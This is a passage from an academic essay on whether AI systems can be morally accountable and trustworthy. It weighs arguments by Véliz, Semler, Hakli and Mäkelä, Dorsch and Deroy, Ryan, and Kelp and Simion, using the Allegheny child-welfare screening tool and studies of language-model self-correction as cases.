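Several forms of accountability involve no punishment. A hospital that asks a planner for its reasons, corrects it or withdraws it from use isn't trying to make it suffer, and neither is a court that seizes a ship. Sparrow's point doesn't undermine these forms of accountability. It does matter to a victim who wants the wrongdoer to suffer, because nothing done to the machine will satisfy her.

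### Pain and moral understanding

Véliz's main argument concerns what a machine can understand. Philosophers of mind imagine zombies, which are exact physical duplicates of human beings but have no experiences. Véliz imagines moral zombies, which donate to charity, protect the vulnerable, insult people and betray them, all without feeling empathy or guilt. She thinks that today's algorithms resemble them in some of their tasks, such as choosing job candidates. She argues that neither could be a moral agent:

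1. An agent is accountable only if it can guide its conduct by recognising other people's moral claims.
2. To do this, it must understand what it is to inflict pain on someone.
3. Only a being that has experienced pain can understand this.
4. Algorithms and moral zombies experience nothing.
5. Therefore, they are not accountable.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. The zombie steps back, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping, but it would treat the person's struggle as an instruction rather than a reason.

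Véliz allows that people can sympathise with a pain they have never felt. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour by extrapolating from other pains. In Véliz's view, sentience gives people a kind of internal laboratory in which they imagine the consequences of an act and flinch or feel pleased at the prospect. A machine without sentience could at most have a list of "values" with numerical weights. She follows Hume in thinking that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally.

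Véliz admits that she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she cannot prove it of rocks either, and she puts the burden of proof on those who think that algorithms are sentient. She accepts that people, like machines, are partly programmed, in their case by genes and culture, but she argues that feelings help people to revise their programming. Someone with a religious upbringing may change the course of her life because she feels dissatisfied. By contrast, the algorithms that find customers for low-quality for-profit colleges search the poorest postal codes for people who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans, and they cannot decide that this is wrong and look for more ethical work.

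That example is dated, because a language model asked to find such customers might well object. Véliz could say that the objection is another product of its training. But then refusing a bad task would no longer distinguish beings that understand from beings that do not, and her argument would depend more on the claim about experience.

She also predicts that machines will fail in practice. A programmer who wants an algorithm to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry. It would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but the algorithm would still be following a proxy for morality and would go wrong in any situation its rules did not cover.

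If this is right, systems that lack feeling will behave unreliably. But the failure she describes comes from following a list of explicit rules, which modern learned models don't have. They do have their own proxies, because they learn from examples and ratings that only approximate what people care about. Feeling would not obviously fix this, since it can also cause failures, as when a father skips his daughter's vaccination because he cannot bear to see her cry.

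### Semler's four capacities

Semler argues that an agent could have every capacity that moral agency requires without being conscious. She defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, one that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible. She then examines action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding.

On the standard theory of action, behaviour is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler thinks that none of these has to feel like anything. For example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and brings her passport when she travels to Zurich, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and this desire need not feel like anything either. Some philosophers define desire in terms of pleasure, but Semler objects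 that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure must be distinct from the desire.

Kaitlyn and Thea are both conscious, however, so their cases show only that a conscious person can have beliefs and desires she does not feel. Semler needs to show that something without consciousness can have them. A critic could say that such a state counts as a belief only because Kaitlyn could bring it to mind. The leading theories of belief support Semler better. They define belief by what it represents, by the patterns of behaviour it explains or by its causal role, and do not mention feeling.

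Having moral concepts takes more than using moral words correctly. Semler suggests, for example, that someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that dogs are scary and cats are cute. A moral agent should also be able to tell a moral rule from a convention. Pain is the difficult concept, and Semler distinguishes between the concept we have from feeling pain ourselves and the one we use when somebody else is hurt. An agent with only the second concept could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that it affects how they behave, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations.

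Semler discusses Raffaele Rodogno's objection that nobody can use the concept "morally wrong" correctly without mastering when certain emotions are appropriate. (Allan Gibbard's account of norms also ties moral judgement to guilt and anger.) Rodogno compares an agent without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that measures the frequency of light. She could draw most of the inferences that sighted people draw about red, but not those that depend on how it looks, such as its connection with certain moods. Semler replies that she could learn that blue calms people, and even why, and that denying her any concept of red would be far too strict.

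That seems right, but the woman would depend on sighted people for much of what she knew. If she had to choose colours for a hospital ward, she would have to rely on their reports. A planner that feels nothing would similarly have to rely on its patients' reports to judge which treatments are painful, and it would not know what those reports left out.

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. An agent must notice morally relevant facts, treat them as reasons, and change its decision when the reasons change. Suppose Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would injure nobody. He notices that the injury matters morally, counts it against the quick route, and takes the slower one. Véliz holds that an agent must also feel the pull of a reason. Semler accepts that feelings usually guide people but points out that they also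 mislead them, especially when people's own interests are at stake. If we discovered that someone had made a series of sensitive moral decisions without being influenced by feelings, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

Semler adds that an agent without feelings could still want other people to be well off. It might even want more for others than for itself, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying its own wishes. This answers Hume's point about motivation only if a state without feeling can be a desire, so her argument about moral reasons depends on her argument about action.

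The dispute with Véliz is sharpest over moral understanding. Semler draws on Alison Hills's account, in which someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, infer the wrongness from the reasons and the reasons from the wrongness, and do the same in similar cases. The triage model that stopped disadvantaging deaf patients before anyone flagged them would show one of these abilities, at least outwardly. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling.

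Véliz claims that an agent needs some experience to extrapolate from, but Semler replies that extrapolation often fails. For example, Mel has been sad, but someone with depression could fairly object if she claimed to understand depression on that basis. People also know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though they cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

These examples weaken the claim that understanding comes from having had a similar experience, but everyone in them has felt something. People who worry about an octopus suppose that it feels something like the pain they have felt themselves. Semler concedes that her claim is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness.

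Véliz concludes that psychopaths are not full moral agents because they lack remorse and sympathy, even though they are often intelligent and can discuss moral arguments. Semler replies that they may simply be bad moral agents, or that they may fall short for another reason, such as poor self-control. Psychopaths are also sentient, so even if they are not moral agents, a lack of sentience cannot be the reason. Véliz recognizes this and claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, citing a correlation between callousness and tolerance of pain. But that correlation cannot show what a being that felt nothing at all would understand.

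Semler therefore argues that her opponents must explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why having felt pain should help someone understand morality more broadly. The second is difficult to explain. A clerk who reads a neighbour's medical records out of curiosity may hurt nobody, because the neighbour never finds out. The clerk can understand that this is wrong without thinking about pain. Véliz could reply that the clerk imagines how exposed he would feel in the neighbour's place. He may, but he could also just know that the records are private.

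### Designed agents

Hakli and Mäkelä argue differently. They notice that critics often pick out a capacity that robots lack, to which engineers reply that they can build it into the next generation. So for the sake of argument they grant robots every capacity that anyone has thought necessary for moral agency, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own values. They think that such a robot might still not be responsible, because it also matters how an agent acquired its capacities and values:

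1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous.
2. An agent is not autonomous in acting on values that it did not arrange to have and cannot shed.
3. Engineers give robots their basic values, and robots cannot shed them.
4. Therefore, robots are not morally responsible for actions rooted in those values.

The claim about autonomy comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who imagines two equally talented philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Beth has decided, after years of reflection, that many things matter more to her than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to instil the same values in Beth. Afterwards Beth loves working all day and, like Ann, endorses her values on reflection. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds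 are now alike in every relevant respect.

Mele thinks an agent's values can be compelled even if, like a robot, it had no earlier values to erase. If a devil created an agent with values that the agent could not shed, he thinks those values would be compelled too. Hakli and Mäkelä also reject the suggestion that a robot avoids the problem by learning. A robot needs some objective before it will do anything, including learn, so somebody has to programme its reward function, the formula that scores how well it is doing. Hakli and Mäkelä treat this function as one of the robot's own attitudes.

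Many current systems do not fit this description. Engineers use a reward function to adjust a model during training, but the finished model can run without it and need not aim at reward. Hakli and Mäkelä could apply their point instead to the dispositions that training produced, since the model did not arrange those either.

The argument is harder to confine to machines. Hakli and Mäkelä know that genes and upbringing shape human beings, but they reply that the kind of influence is what matters. In their example, a soldier's son adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to doubt what he is doing, and he eventually becomes a peace activist. He could shed the values his father gave him, but people cannot shed some of their attachments. Most parents did not choose to love their children and could not stop if they tried, yet we would blame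 a father who bribed a school to admit his son. Hakli and Mäkelä also say that a compelled value need not come from an agent, so they cannot exempt the father from their argument on the ground that nobody designed him. They could say that he has other values to weigh against his love for his son, but a robot might also have several values.

Philosophers use stories like Beth's to ask whether anyone could be responsible in a world where earlier causes determine everything. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe the manipulation argument as common in the literature on free will. The replies there apply to machines too. Suppose that, ten years after the brainwashing, Beth steals a student's idea to keep up her publication rate. Someone who thinks responsibility depends only on an agent's present capacities will blame her, because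 she knows stealing ideas is wrong and can decide not to. On that view, a designed agent with the same capacities could be responsible too.

Someone who thinks that history matters may excuse Beth. But a designer might satisfy the historical condition by giving an agent starting values that it can later examine and replace, much as parents do when things go well. This would be hard to engineer, and a company selling treatment planners would have little reason to try, since hospitals want a planner to keep the values it came with. In a thesis, Gudmunsen argues that designed systems generally lack autonomy, although some kinds of design might produce it, and that the most promising route to autonomy is to let artificial agents evolve.

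The argument from design therefore works against most systems people are likely to build, but it does not show that a designed agent could never be responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä repeat the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) and also argue that people and robots cannot together form a morally responsible collective agent. If so, when a clinician and an AI planner settle on a wrong dose, they do not share the blame as a team.

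### What the premises rule out

Even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right about autonomy, minimal accountability is still possible. Beth's colleagues can ask her why she missed a meeting, and the dean can change her timetable based on her answer, no matter who gave her the values that kept her at her desk. The operator did much the same with S1.

Himma's claim about pride and shame is a more serious objection to machine accountability. If it is true, censuring a machine without consciousness is always irrational, so such a machine can't be accountable in the censure sense. Floridi and Sanders would have to fall back on their weaker definition, which requires only that the machine be the source of the good or evil. The account-giving sense is less affected, since a forum can question a system, judge its conduct and restrict its use without reproaching it.

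Véliz's premises have the broadest consequences. If only a sentient being can respond to moral reasons, a machine that feels nothing cannot be norm-responsive, so it fails the stricter version of the correction sense. It can still meet the lenient version, since the triage model did not have to understand poverty to stop putting poor patients last. Véliz also rejects Floridi and Sanders's distinction between accountability and responsibility. In her view, identifying someone as a moral agent already makes her a proper target of praise or blame. A defender of minimal accountability can give up the term "moral agent" and keep the practices of asking, correcting and restricting.

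Such a defender can therefore accept most of what these critics say. She can agree that machines feel no shame, do not know what pain is like, cannot suffer punishment and do not deserve blame, because she never claimed otherwise. She should be careful about citing Semler for support, though. Semler's argument removes one obstacle to machine accountability, but her nonconscious agent still needs beliefs, moral concepts and moral understanding, and she criticises Floridi and Sanders for stretching the concept of moral agency to cover much simpler systems.

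The two sides would still disagree about what an injured person can get from a machine even if they dropped the word "moral". Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. A patient who has received an overdose might welcome the explanation and the money. She might also want whoever harmed her to understand what she went through, which a machine without feelings cannot do if Véliz is right.

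Véliz and Semler would also disagree about how machines behave in new situations. Véliz expects a machine without feelings to go wrong in situations its instructions don't cover, while Semler thinks it could find other ways to learn what matters. A hospital could test this by giving clinicians and a planner cases in which patients show pain in ways new to both. If the planner did as well as the clinicians, its lack of feeling would not have made it less reliable on those cases. If it did worse, the hospital would still have to find out whether the cause was a lack of feelings or only a lack of data.

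## The view that minimal accountability is only reliability

John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy argued in 2024 that a machine can easily be accountable in a minimal sense, but that such accountability is valuable only because it makes the machine more reliable. They think that what a hospital needs to know about its planner is how reliable it is. The hospital would learn this by testing the planner against clinicians on new cases.

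Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used since August 2016. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. The tool combines the county's child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and other records on everyone named in the report into a score from 1 to 20. The county investigates the highest-scoring cases by default and leaves most of the others to the screener. An inaccurate score can send investigators to a harmless family or leave a child in danger.

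When Kawakami and colleagues interviewed screeners in 2022, they heard complaints that the score rises as allegations accumulate. Parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other again and again, so a vindictive parent could raise the score of a child who is perfectly safe. Suppose the tool learned to stop raising the score for retaliatory reports. It would then be accountable in the correction sense. Dorsch and Deroy's argument can be set out like this:

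1. A system is minimally accountable if it can correct its behaviour to comply with moral norms.
2. A statistical model that measures its errors and uses them to update its predictions can do this.
3. The Allegheny tool is such a model, so it is already minimally accountable.
4. Correcting its errors makes the tool more trustworthy only by making it more reliable.
5. People should call a system trustworthy only when they mean something more than that it is reliable.
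6. Therefore, minimal accountability is no reason to call a system trustworthy.
7. A richer kind of accountability would require the system to understand moral norms or feel their force.
8. Even that would not help a user tell the system's right scores from its wrong ones.
9. Therefore, developers should aim for reliable systems, not morally trustworthy ones.

Step 5 is a rule for scientists and policymakers. They should replace "trustworthy" with "reliable" whenever they can do so without losing anything, because talk of trust may lead people to think that a machine is open to moral appraisal.

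### Who corrects the Allegheny tool

Step 3 is wrong about the tool as the county uses it. A statistical model's errors fall while analysts train it, but this model does not keep reducing its errors as calls come in. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain how they built the second version from referrals made between 2010 and 2014. They started with 451 variables and used LASSO, a method that drops variables that add little to the prediction, which left 126 weighted variables. They describe quality checks and maintenance by staff, but no way for the tool to revise its own weights.

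The first version contained two models. One estimated the chance that the child would be removed from home within two years, and the other the chance that someone would report the child again. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. If an older child scored 12 for removal and 15 for another report, and a younger one scored 7 and 11, the screener saw 15.

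The analysts dropped the model that predicted further reports, partly because a high score could reflect a custody dispute or repeated calls about the same issue. They also found that it tended to overrepresent Black children and added nothing to the removal model when they compared the scores with hospital records of injuries. So the county corrected a mistake much like the one Dorsch and Deroy describe, but it was people who noticed and corrected it. The correction may also be incomplete, because the second version still counts reports about the child over the past 90, 365 and 548 days, and a run of malicious calls might still affect the score.

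Dorsch and Deroy could choose another example, such as a system that retrains itself every night, but the county's experience also casts doubt on step 2. The old model made no statistical error when it gave a high score to a child in a custody battle, because more calls were likely. Further training would have made it better at predicting those calls. Reducing a model's errors brings it closer to its target, but it brings the model closer to a moral norm only if someone chose the target with that norm in mind.

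The county has kept the tool, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes a third version with revised rules. A report now counts as high-risk if the score is at least 18 and the household includes a child under 16, and as low-risk if the score is at most 12 and all the children are at least 7. Supervisors can override the default decision in both cases and regularly do. The department's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, but the 2024 document describes it as an estimate of the likelihood of removal, a different outcome.

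According to Project Milk Carton's *The Number That Knocks* (2026), an article in an advocacy newsletter, a federal disability-discrimination inquiry into a "Pittsburgh-area tool" has been open since 2022 with no public findings.

### Identity or cause

Step 4 could mean that minimal accountability and reliability are the same thing, or that one produces the other.

Minimal accountability and reliability are not the same thing. A pocket calculator is very reliable but cannot correct itself. Menace, a matchbox machine that learned to play noughts and crosses, adjusted its beads after every game but played badly until it had lost many games.

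It is more plausible that correction causes reliability. Regular servicing makes a car safer only by keeping parts like the brakes and tyres in order. A buyer who knew the exact condition of every part could ignore the service history, but buyers don't know this, so they ask for it. Similarly, someone who knew a planner's true reliability would learn nothing more about how far to rely on it from hearing that it corrects its mistakes. But a hospital knows only the planner's measured reliability, so from hearing this it might learn, for instance, that a fault found in March is unlikely to recur in June. Dorsch and Deroy can therefore be right that correction matters only through reliability, and a user may still have good reason to ask about it.

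Dorsch and Deroy's own account of reliability gives correction a large role. They define reliability much as Goldman does, as consistent competence, and argue that a system is reliable only if it monitors its decisions, compares them with an internal model of its performance, and uses the result to control what it does next. They compare this to procedural metacognition, the largely implicit monitoring that leads a person to recheck a sum because it feels wrong. A calculator seems to be reliable without this capacity, but a system whose surroundings keep changing may well need it. If so, the accountability they dismiss is much the same as the metacognition they recommend.

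So they object to the word rather than the capacity. We can apply their substitution test to "accountable" as well as to "trustworthy". Two planners may have the same error rate even though staff can correct only one of them, so replacing "accountable" with "reliable" loses information that "correctable" would preserve. A defender of minimal accountability who relies on the correction sense has to say what "accountable" adds to "correctable".

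She might answer that the correction has to follow a moral norm. Dorsch and Deroy could reply by building the norm into the task. If the task is to find children in danger without rewarding malicious callers, a tool that discounts their calls is simply more reliable at it. This reply works only because someone has already made a moral judgement about what the task should be.

### Would it help if the tool understood norms?

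For steps 7 and 8, Dorsch and Deroy draw on Allan Gibbard's theory of norms. When two dogs meet on neutral ground, they go through an elaborate ritual. Gibbard thinks natural selection produced such patterns because they help animals coordinate. The dogs' emotions move them to keep to the pattern without their deciding to, and in that sense they have internalised a norm. Humans can also put a norm into words and decide to follow it. Dorsch and Deroy conclude that a rule is a norm for an agent only if the agent feels it or understands it. A child, for example, may choose not to steal because stealing is wrong. They think a model updating its weights is more like Jupiter, which obeys the laws of physics without choosing anything.

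Véliz would agree with much of this. But Dorsch and Deroy add that the screener would be no better off even if the machine had these capacities. Suppose the county replaced the tool with a morally perfect person who read the records and announced a score. The screener would still not know whether the score was right. A person can be morally perfect without knowing how strongly a parent's jail record predicts harm to a child, and someone with no morals might know this very well.

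Knowing which norm lay behind a score, such as that good parents ought not to have criminal records, might help the screener. But engineers could make the tool list the main factors behind its score without giving it any grasp of norms. Knowing the tool's emotions would help her even less, because if she heard that it had given a score of 15 out of fear rather than sadness, she would still have to find out what it was afraid of.

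Dorsch and Deroy do think that moral trustworthiness matters when there is no track record. You might let your partner cut your hair although he has never cut anyone's, because you know he cares how you would feel if he were careless. Your trust then makes up for the missing evidence of skill. Dorsch and Deroy think this gap need not arise for a model trained on data with known outcomes, since developers can measure how well it performs.

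One evaluation supports the view that a tool can do good without understanding norms. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites its finding that, among the highest-risk reports, introducing the tool reduced the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. For comparison, the evaluators used reports that the tool did not affect. The county has an interest in this result, but if the result is right, a tool with no concept of racial justice made decisions more equal.

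The argument about the perfect human being is less convincing, because a good colleague would do more than announce a score. She might point out that all five calls this month came from a father who is suing for custody, or admit that the records were too thin to support any score. Engineers could program a tool to do both, now that people have thought of them. The ability to respond to norms would be useful for problems that nobody has thought of yet, where it could help the screener decide when to distrust a score.

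The Allegheny tool is also a poor example of a model with known outcomes. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that true rates of maltreatment are very difficult, if not impossible, to determine. They trained the model to predict court-ordered removals instead, so it could predict them accurately and still reproduce the mistakes of caseworkers and judges.

To check for this, they looked at hospital records. Children with a high-risk report had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital visit for an injury. As a control they used cancer, which the score should not predict. For all children together, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.23, which could be due to chance. For children who were not Black, however, it was 1.68, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.16 to 2.43. The score may therefore pick up something besides the risk of abuse, such as how often a family uses the hospital.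 (Franke's reply to Dorsch and Deroy concerns cases where reliability cannot be measured.)

### F1 and confidence in a single case

Even a reliable tool is sometimes wrong, so the screener has to decide when to follow it. Dorsch and Deroy propose that the Allegheny tool display a second number, a "reliability score", next to the risk score. It might show that the tool was 80 per cent confident that a case scored 18, or only 20 per cent. They would add a short explanation, for example that a parent had recently faced drug charges and that the reliability score would have been much lower without those charges.

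They mistakenly equate this second number with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that the model was right to flag, and recall is the share of the cases it should have flagged that it did flag. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 children are in danger and a tool flags 75 children, of whom 60 are in danger. Its precision is 60/75, or 0.8, and its recall is 60/100, or 0.6. Its F1 score is then 0.96/1.4, or about 0.69. This score measures the tool's performance over the whole set of cases, so a screener cannot use it to work out which 15 flagged children are safe or which 40 children in danger the tool missed.

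For the second version of the Allegheny tool, Vaithianathan and colleagues report that 47.6 per cent of the reports flagged as high-risk in the test data led to a child's removal within two years. The flag caught 53.7 per cent of all reports that led to a removal. This gives an F1 of about 0.50. Out of every 1,000 reports, the tool would flag 238, of which 113 would lead to a removal and 125 would not. It would fail to flag another 98 that did. (The test data included only reports that staff had chosen to investigate.)

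A confidence value, by contrast, belongs to a single prediction. A model might assign 0.9 to its prediction for one family and 0.55 to its prediction for another. Such values are well calibrated if the model is right about nine times in ten when it assigns 0.9, and likewise for other values. Dorsch and Deroy's proposal needs this kind of number. They mention that some models estimate a probability for each case, so their confusion about F1 doesn't ruin the proposal.

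But the Allegheny score already expresses a probability. A child who scores 20 is among the 5 per cent with the highest predicted chance of removal, and about 55 per cent of the children with that score in the test data were removed within two years. It is therefore hard to see what "80 per cent confident that this case scores 18" could mean, since fixed weights applied to the same records always give the same score. (Screeners have seen the score change between runs for no obvious reason, but presumably something in the records had changed.)

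A second number could more usefully show how well the records support the score. In the second version, a variable takes the value zero if its data are missing, so a family that has just moved to the county might get a low score because the county has few records on it. A warning that the records were sparse would give the screener a reason to pay more attention to what the caller said.

### What happens when people see the numbers

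Dorsch and Deroy cite two experiments in support of reliability scores. In one, by Zhang and colleagues (2020), people used a model's advice to predict whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Dorsch and Deroy report that seeing the model's confidence helped people decide when to rely on it and made the joint decisions more accurate. But Zhang and colleagues concluded that confidence values helped people calibrate their trust and were not enough to improve their decisions. They suggested that improvement may also depend on whether people know things that the model does not.

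Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) showed people several indicators of a model's performance at once. The model's confidence in its predictions affected how accurate people thought it was, but its overall accuracy, both stated and observed, generally had more influence on whether they followed its advice. This is awkward for the proposal, because people can't tell from overall accuracy which predictions are wrong.

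Call screeners, unlike most people in such experiments, often have information that the model lacks. During the tool's first year, a fault made it display some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the ones they had seen. The screeners had no confidence values, but presumably could do this because they had heard the allegations and could look at the family's records. The same researchers found that decisions moved closer to the children's actual risk of removal after the county introduced the tool, so screeners were not simply ignoring it.

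More recent evidence suggests that the effect of a risk score depends on where it falls on the scale. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle, and they were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with the algorithm, they said it relied too much on historical data and particular risk factors and did not account for context.

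Wildeman studied risk scores, so the caseworkers might have reacted differently to confidence values. But if they also ignored a confidence value next to a middling score, it would not help in the cases where they were most likely to be unsure. At the top of the scale, Allegheny County's screeners see the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a score, so the county would have to change the display before a confidence value could help them there.

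### Ryan on trust and reliance

Ryan (2020) supports step 6 in *In AI We Trust*, where he criticises a European Commission expert group for proposing that people should trust AI itself. He distinguishes three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone is only predicting that she will do what you need. The affective account adds Baier's condition of goodwill, and the normative account requires her to act on a commitment to you and to be open to blame if she fails. AI satisfies only the rational account, which Ryan thinks describes reliance rather than trust.

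Ryan uses Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears sanctions. They can rely on him, and he may disappoint them, but he cannot betray them if they know why he behaves well. The rational agent that Cranefield and Oren describe, which meets its obligations to avoid penalties, resembles this employer. If Ryan is right, sanctions could make such an agent more reliable but not more trustworthy. And since minimal accountability does not involve deserved blame, it could never satisfy the normative account.

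Ryan denies that trust even requires a record of reliability. Following Onora O'Neill, he points out that people make peace with enemies who have broken their word before. His point fits Dorsch and Deroy's haircut example, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that trustworthiness is reliability plus an extra factor.

He also worries that calling AI trustworthy lets developers and users escape responsibility. He argues that when people buy something on eBay, they rely on its algorithms but trust the company and its staff, which leaves the company answerable if the algorithms fail. This concern is a good reason to be careful with the word "trustworthy", but it does not show that no machine could deserve it.

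### Obligations that come from functions

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, defend a position between Ryan's and the view that trustworthiness requires only reliability. They start from Katherine Hawley's example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. If he stops, you may be disappointed, but you have no right to feel betrayed, because he never owed you any. They infer that trust involves expecting someone to do what he ought to do, while reliance involves expecting him to do what he usually does.

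They argue that people can have the first kind of expectation of a machine. A heart's function is to pump blood, so there are facts about how it ought to work, even though it has no mind. Machines have functions too. On their account, being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and a machine's obligations come from its function.

A function can come from the designers' intentions or from the benefits that explain why things of that kind continue to exist. Suppose a company deliberately designs a cancer-detection system that misses the most common tumours. The system does what its designers intended, but it doesn't do what has kept such systems in use. Kelp and Simion give priority to the function that comes from benefits, so they do not have to call this system trustworthy. Their view also differs from one based on reliability alone, as the example of John's sandwiches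 shows, because John was reliable at something he had no obligation to do.

Rune Nyrup objects that a system can fulfil its function and still work against the people who use it. Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, exist because they keep people watching and buying. They may do this by encouraging addictive habits or showing users more and more extreme material. Nyrup compares two systems designed to hold people's attention. The first is also designed to reduce polarisation but does so only slightly, while the second has no other function. Only the second fulfils all its functions, so Kelp and Simion seem to have to call it more trustworthy.

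J. Adam Carter presents the problem as a dilemma. If only functions that involve representing the world accurately, such as identifying tumours, create the relevant obligations, then systems that write computer code or recommend videos cannot be trustworthy. If other functions count too, YouTube's recommender could be perfectly trustworthy while promoting conspiracy theories.

Kelp and Simion choose the second option. They reply that the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, which is not its function. Similarly, someone can be a trustworthy gang member because he promptly carries out a killing his boss ordered. They agree that the recommender's effects give people a moral reason to modify it or stop using it, but deny that this makes it less trustworthy.

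The reply is consistent, but it leaves out much of what people mean by "trustworthy". The gang member's intended victim would be foolish to trust him, even though the boss can. A viewer who asks whether a recommender is trustworthy probably wants to know whether it serves her interests, and learning that it is good at holding her attention will not reassure her.

The first Allegheny tool shows the same difficulty. Its model for predicting further reports worked as designed when it gave a high score to a child in a custody dispute, so by that standard it was trustworthy. The analysts abandoned the model because predicting further reports was not a good way to protect children.

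Nyrup instead derives a system's obligations from the norms that should govern its role in a social practice. A screener ought not to let a caller's grudge count against a family, so a tool that does part of her job should not either. Kelp and Simion object that this would impose moral norms on every factory machine that has replaced a worker. Nyrup could reply that few norms of factory work concern the treatment of other people, while most norms of screening do. His view explains what was wrong with the old model better than theirs does. But it does not require the tool to have any moral capacity, so Dorsch and Deroy could accept his norms as a specification and ask how reliably the tool met it.

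### Full agency or mere reliability

Purves, Sturm and Madock argue in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* that existing accounts of trustworthy AI face a dilemma. An account either reserves trustworthiness for full agents, which makes it nonsense to call AI trustworthy, or sets conditions that amount to mere reliability. Ryan accepts the first option. Kelp and Simion try to avoid both, but on their account, a machine's trustworthiness for a given function depends only on how strongly it is disposed to perform that function properly, which is very close to how reliable it is.

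Purves and colleagues try to avoid this problem by treating an AI system as part of a larger organisation. They consider only systems that help decide whether someone should receive a benefit or face a burden, such as an investigation. They count such a system as trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and publicly provides evidence that it does both.

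The Allegheny tool and the people who run it meet these standards fairly well in some respects. The county dropped a model that could give high scores to families in custody disputes, and it has published its methods and evaluations. But the screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly different entries to find out.

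These conditions require more than reliability, since an equally accurate tool that the county kept secret would not meet them. However, the people who run the tool are the ones who respond to moral facts and publish the evidence. Dorsch and Deroy could therefore accept the whole account and still say that the tool itself is only reliable.

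## Whether self-correction and self-explanation make a system more reliable

Dorsch and Deroy accept that correcting errors can make a system more reliable. People correct the Allegheny tool's errors, so it doesn't test this claim. Language models are a better test, since anyone can ask one to revise an answer, explain it or list its faults. Cranefield and Oren expect accountability to improve an agent's conduct partly through the threat of sanctions and partly through what the agent and others learn from an inquiry.

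If self-correction and self-explanation lower the error rate, Dorsch and Deroy's view gains support. If the error rate stays the same but people learn which answers are wrong, these capacities add something the error rate doesn't measure.

### Revising an answer without help

The simplest experiment is to ask a model a question and then ask it to reconsider its answer without telling it whether the answer was right. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) did this with models from four companies.

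Revision helped most with satisfiability problems, in which the solver has to assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or C)" is true if A and C are both true. With many variables, a solution is hard to find but easy to check by substituting the values. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 75.6 per cent of these problems at the first attempt and 93.6 per cent after revision. On average, revision removed about two-thirds of the models' errors.

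Haiku did worse on multiple-choice questions from a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles. It changed 12.75 per cent of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25 per cent from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 35 to 34.5 per cent. On the satisfiability problems, no model changed more than 2.1 per cent of its answers from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues think the difference may depend on how easily a model can check its work. They had other language models rate how easy each type of puzzle was to check, and revision tended to help more with the types rated easier (a rank correlation of 0.65). Revision did little good, or some harm, on tasks like recommending a film.

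The models also played Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When Haiku could reconsider its clue, it replaced it on about 99 per cent of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. This looks more like a habit of changing answers than an ability to correct errors.

A treatment planner can check a dose against a written maximum, so a second look might well catch an overdose. It is much harder to check whether a child is in danger, and a second look at that judgment could do as much harm as good.

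Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models miss their own errors because they don't know better or because they fail to use what they know. He placed the same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and counted how often the model still reached the right result. He defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

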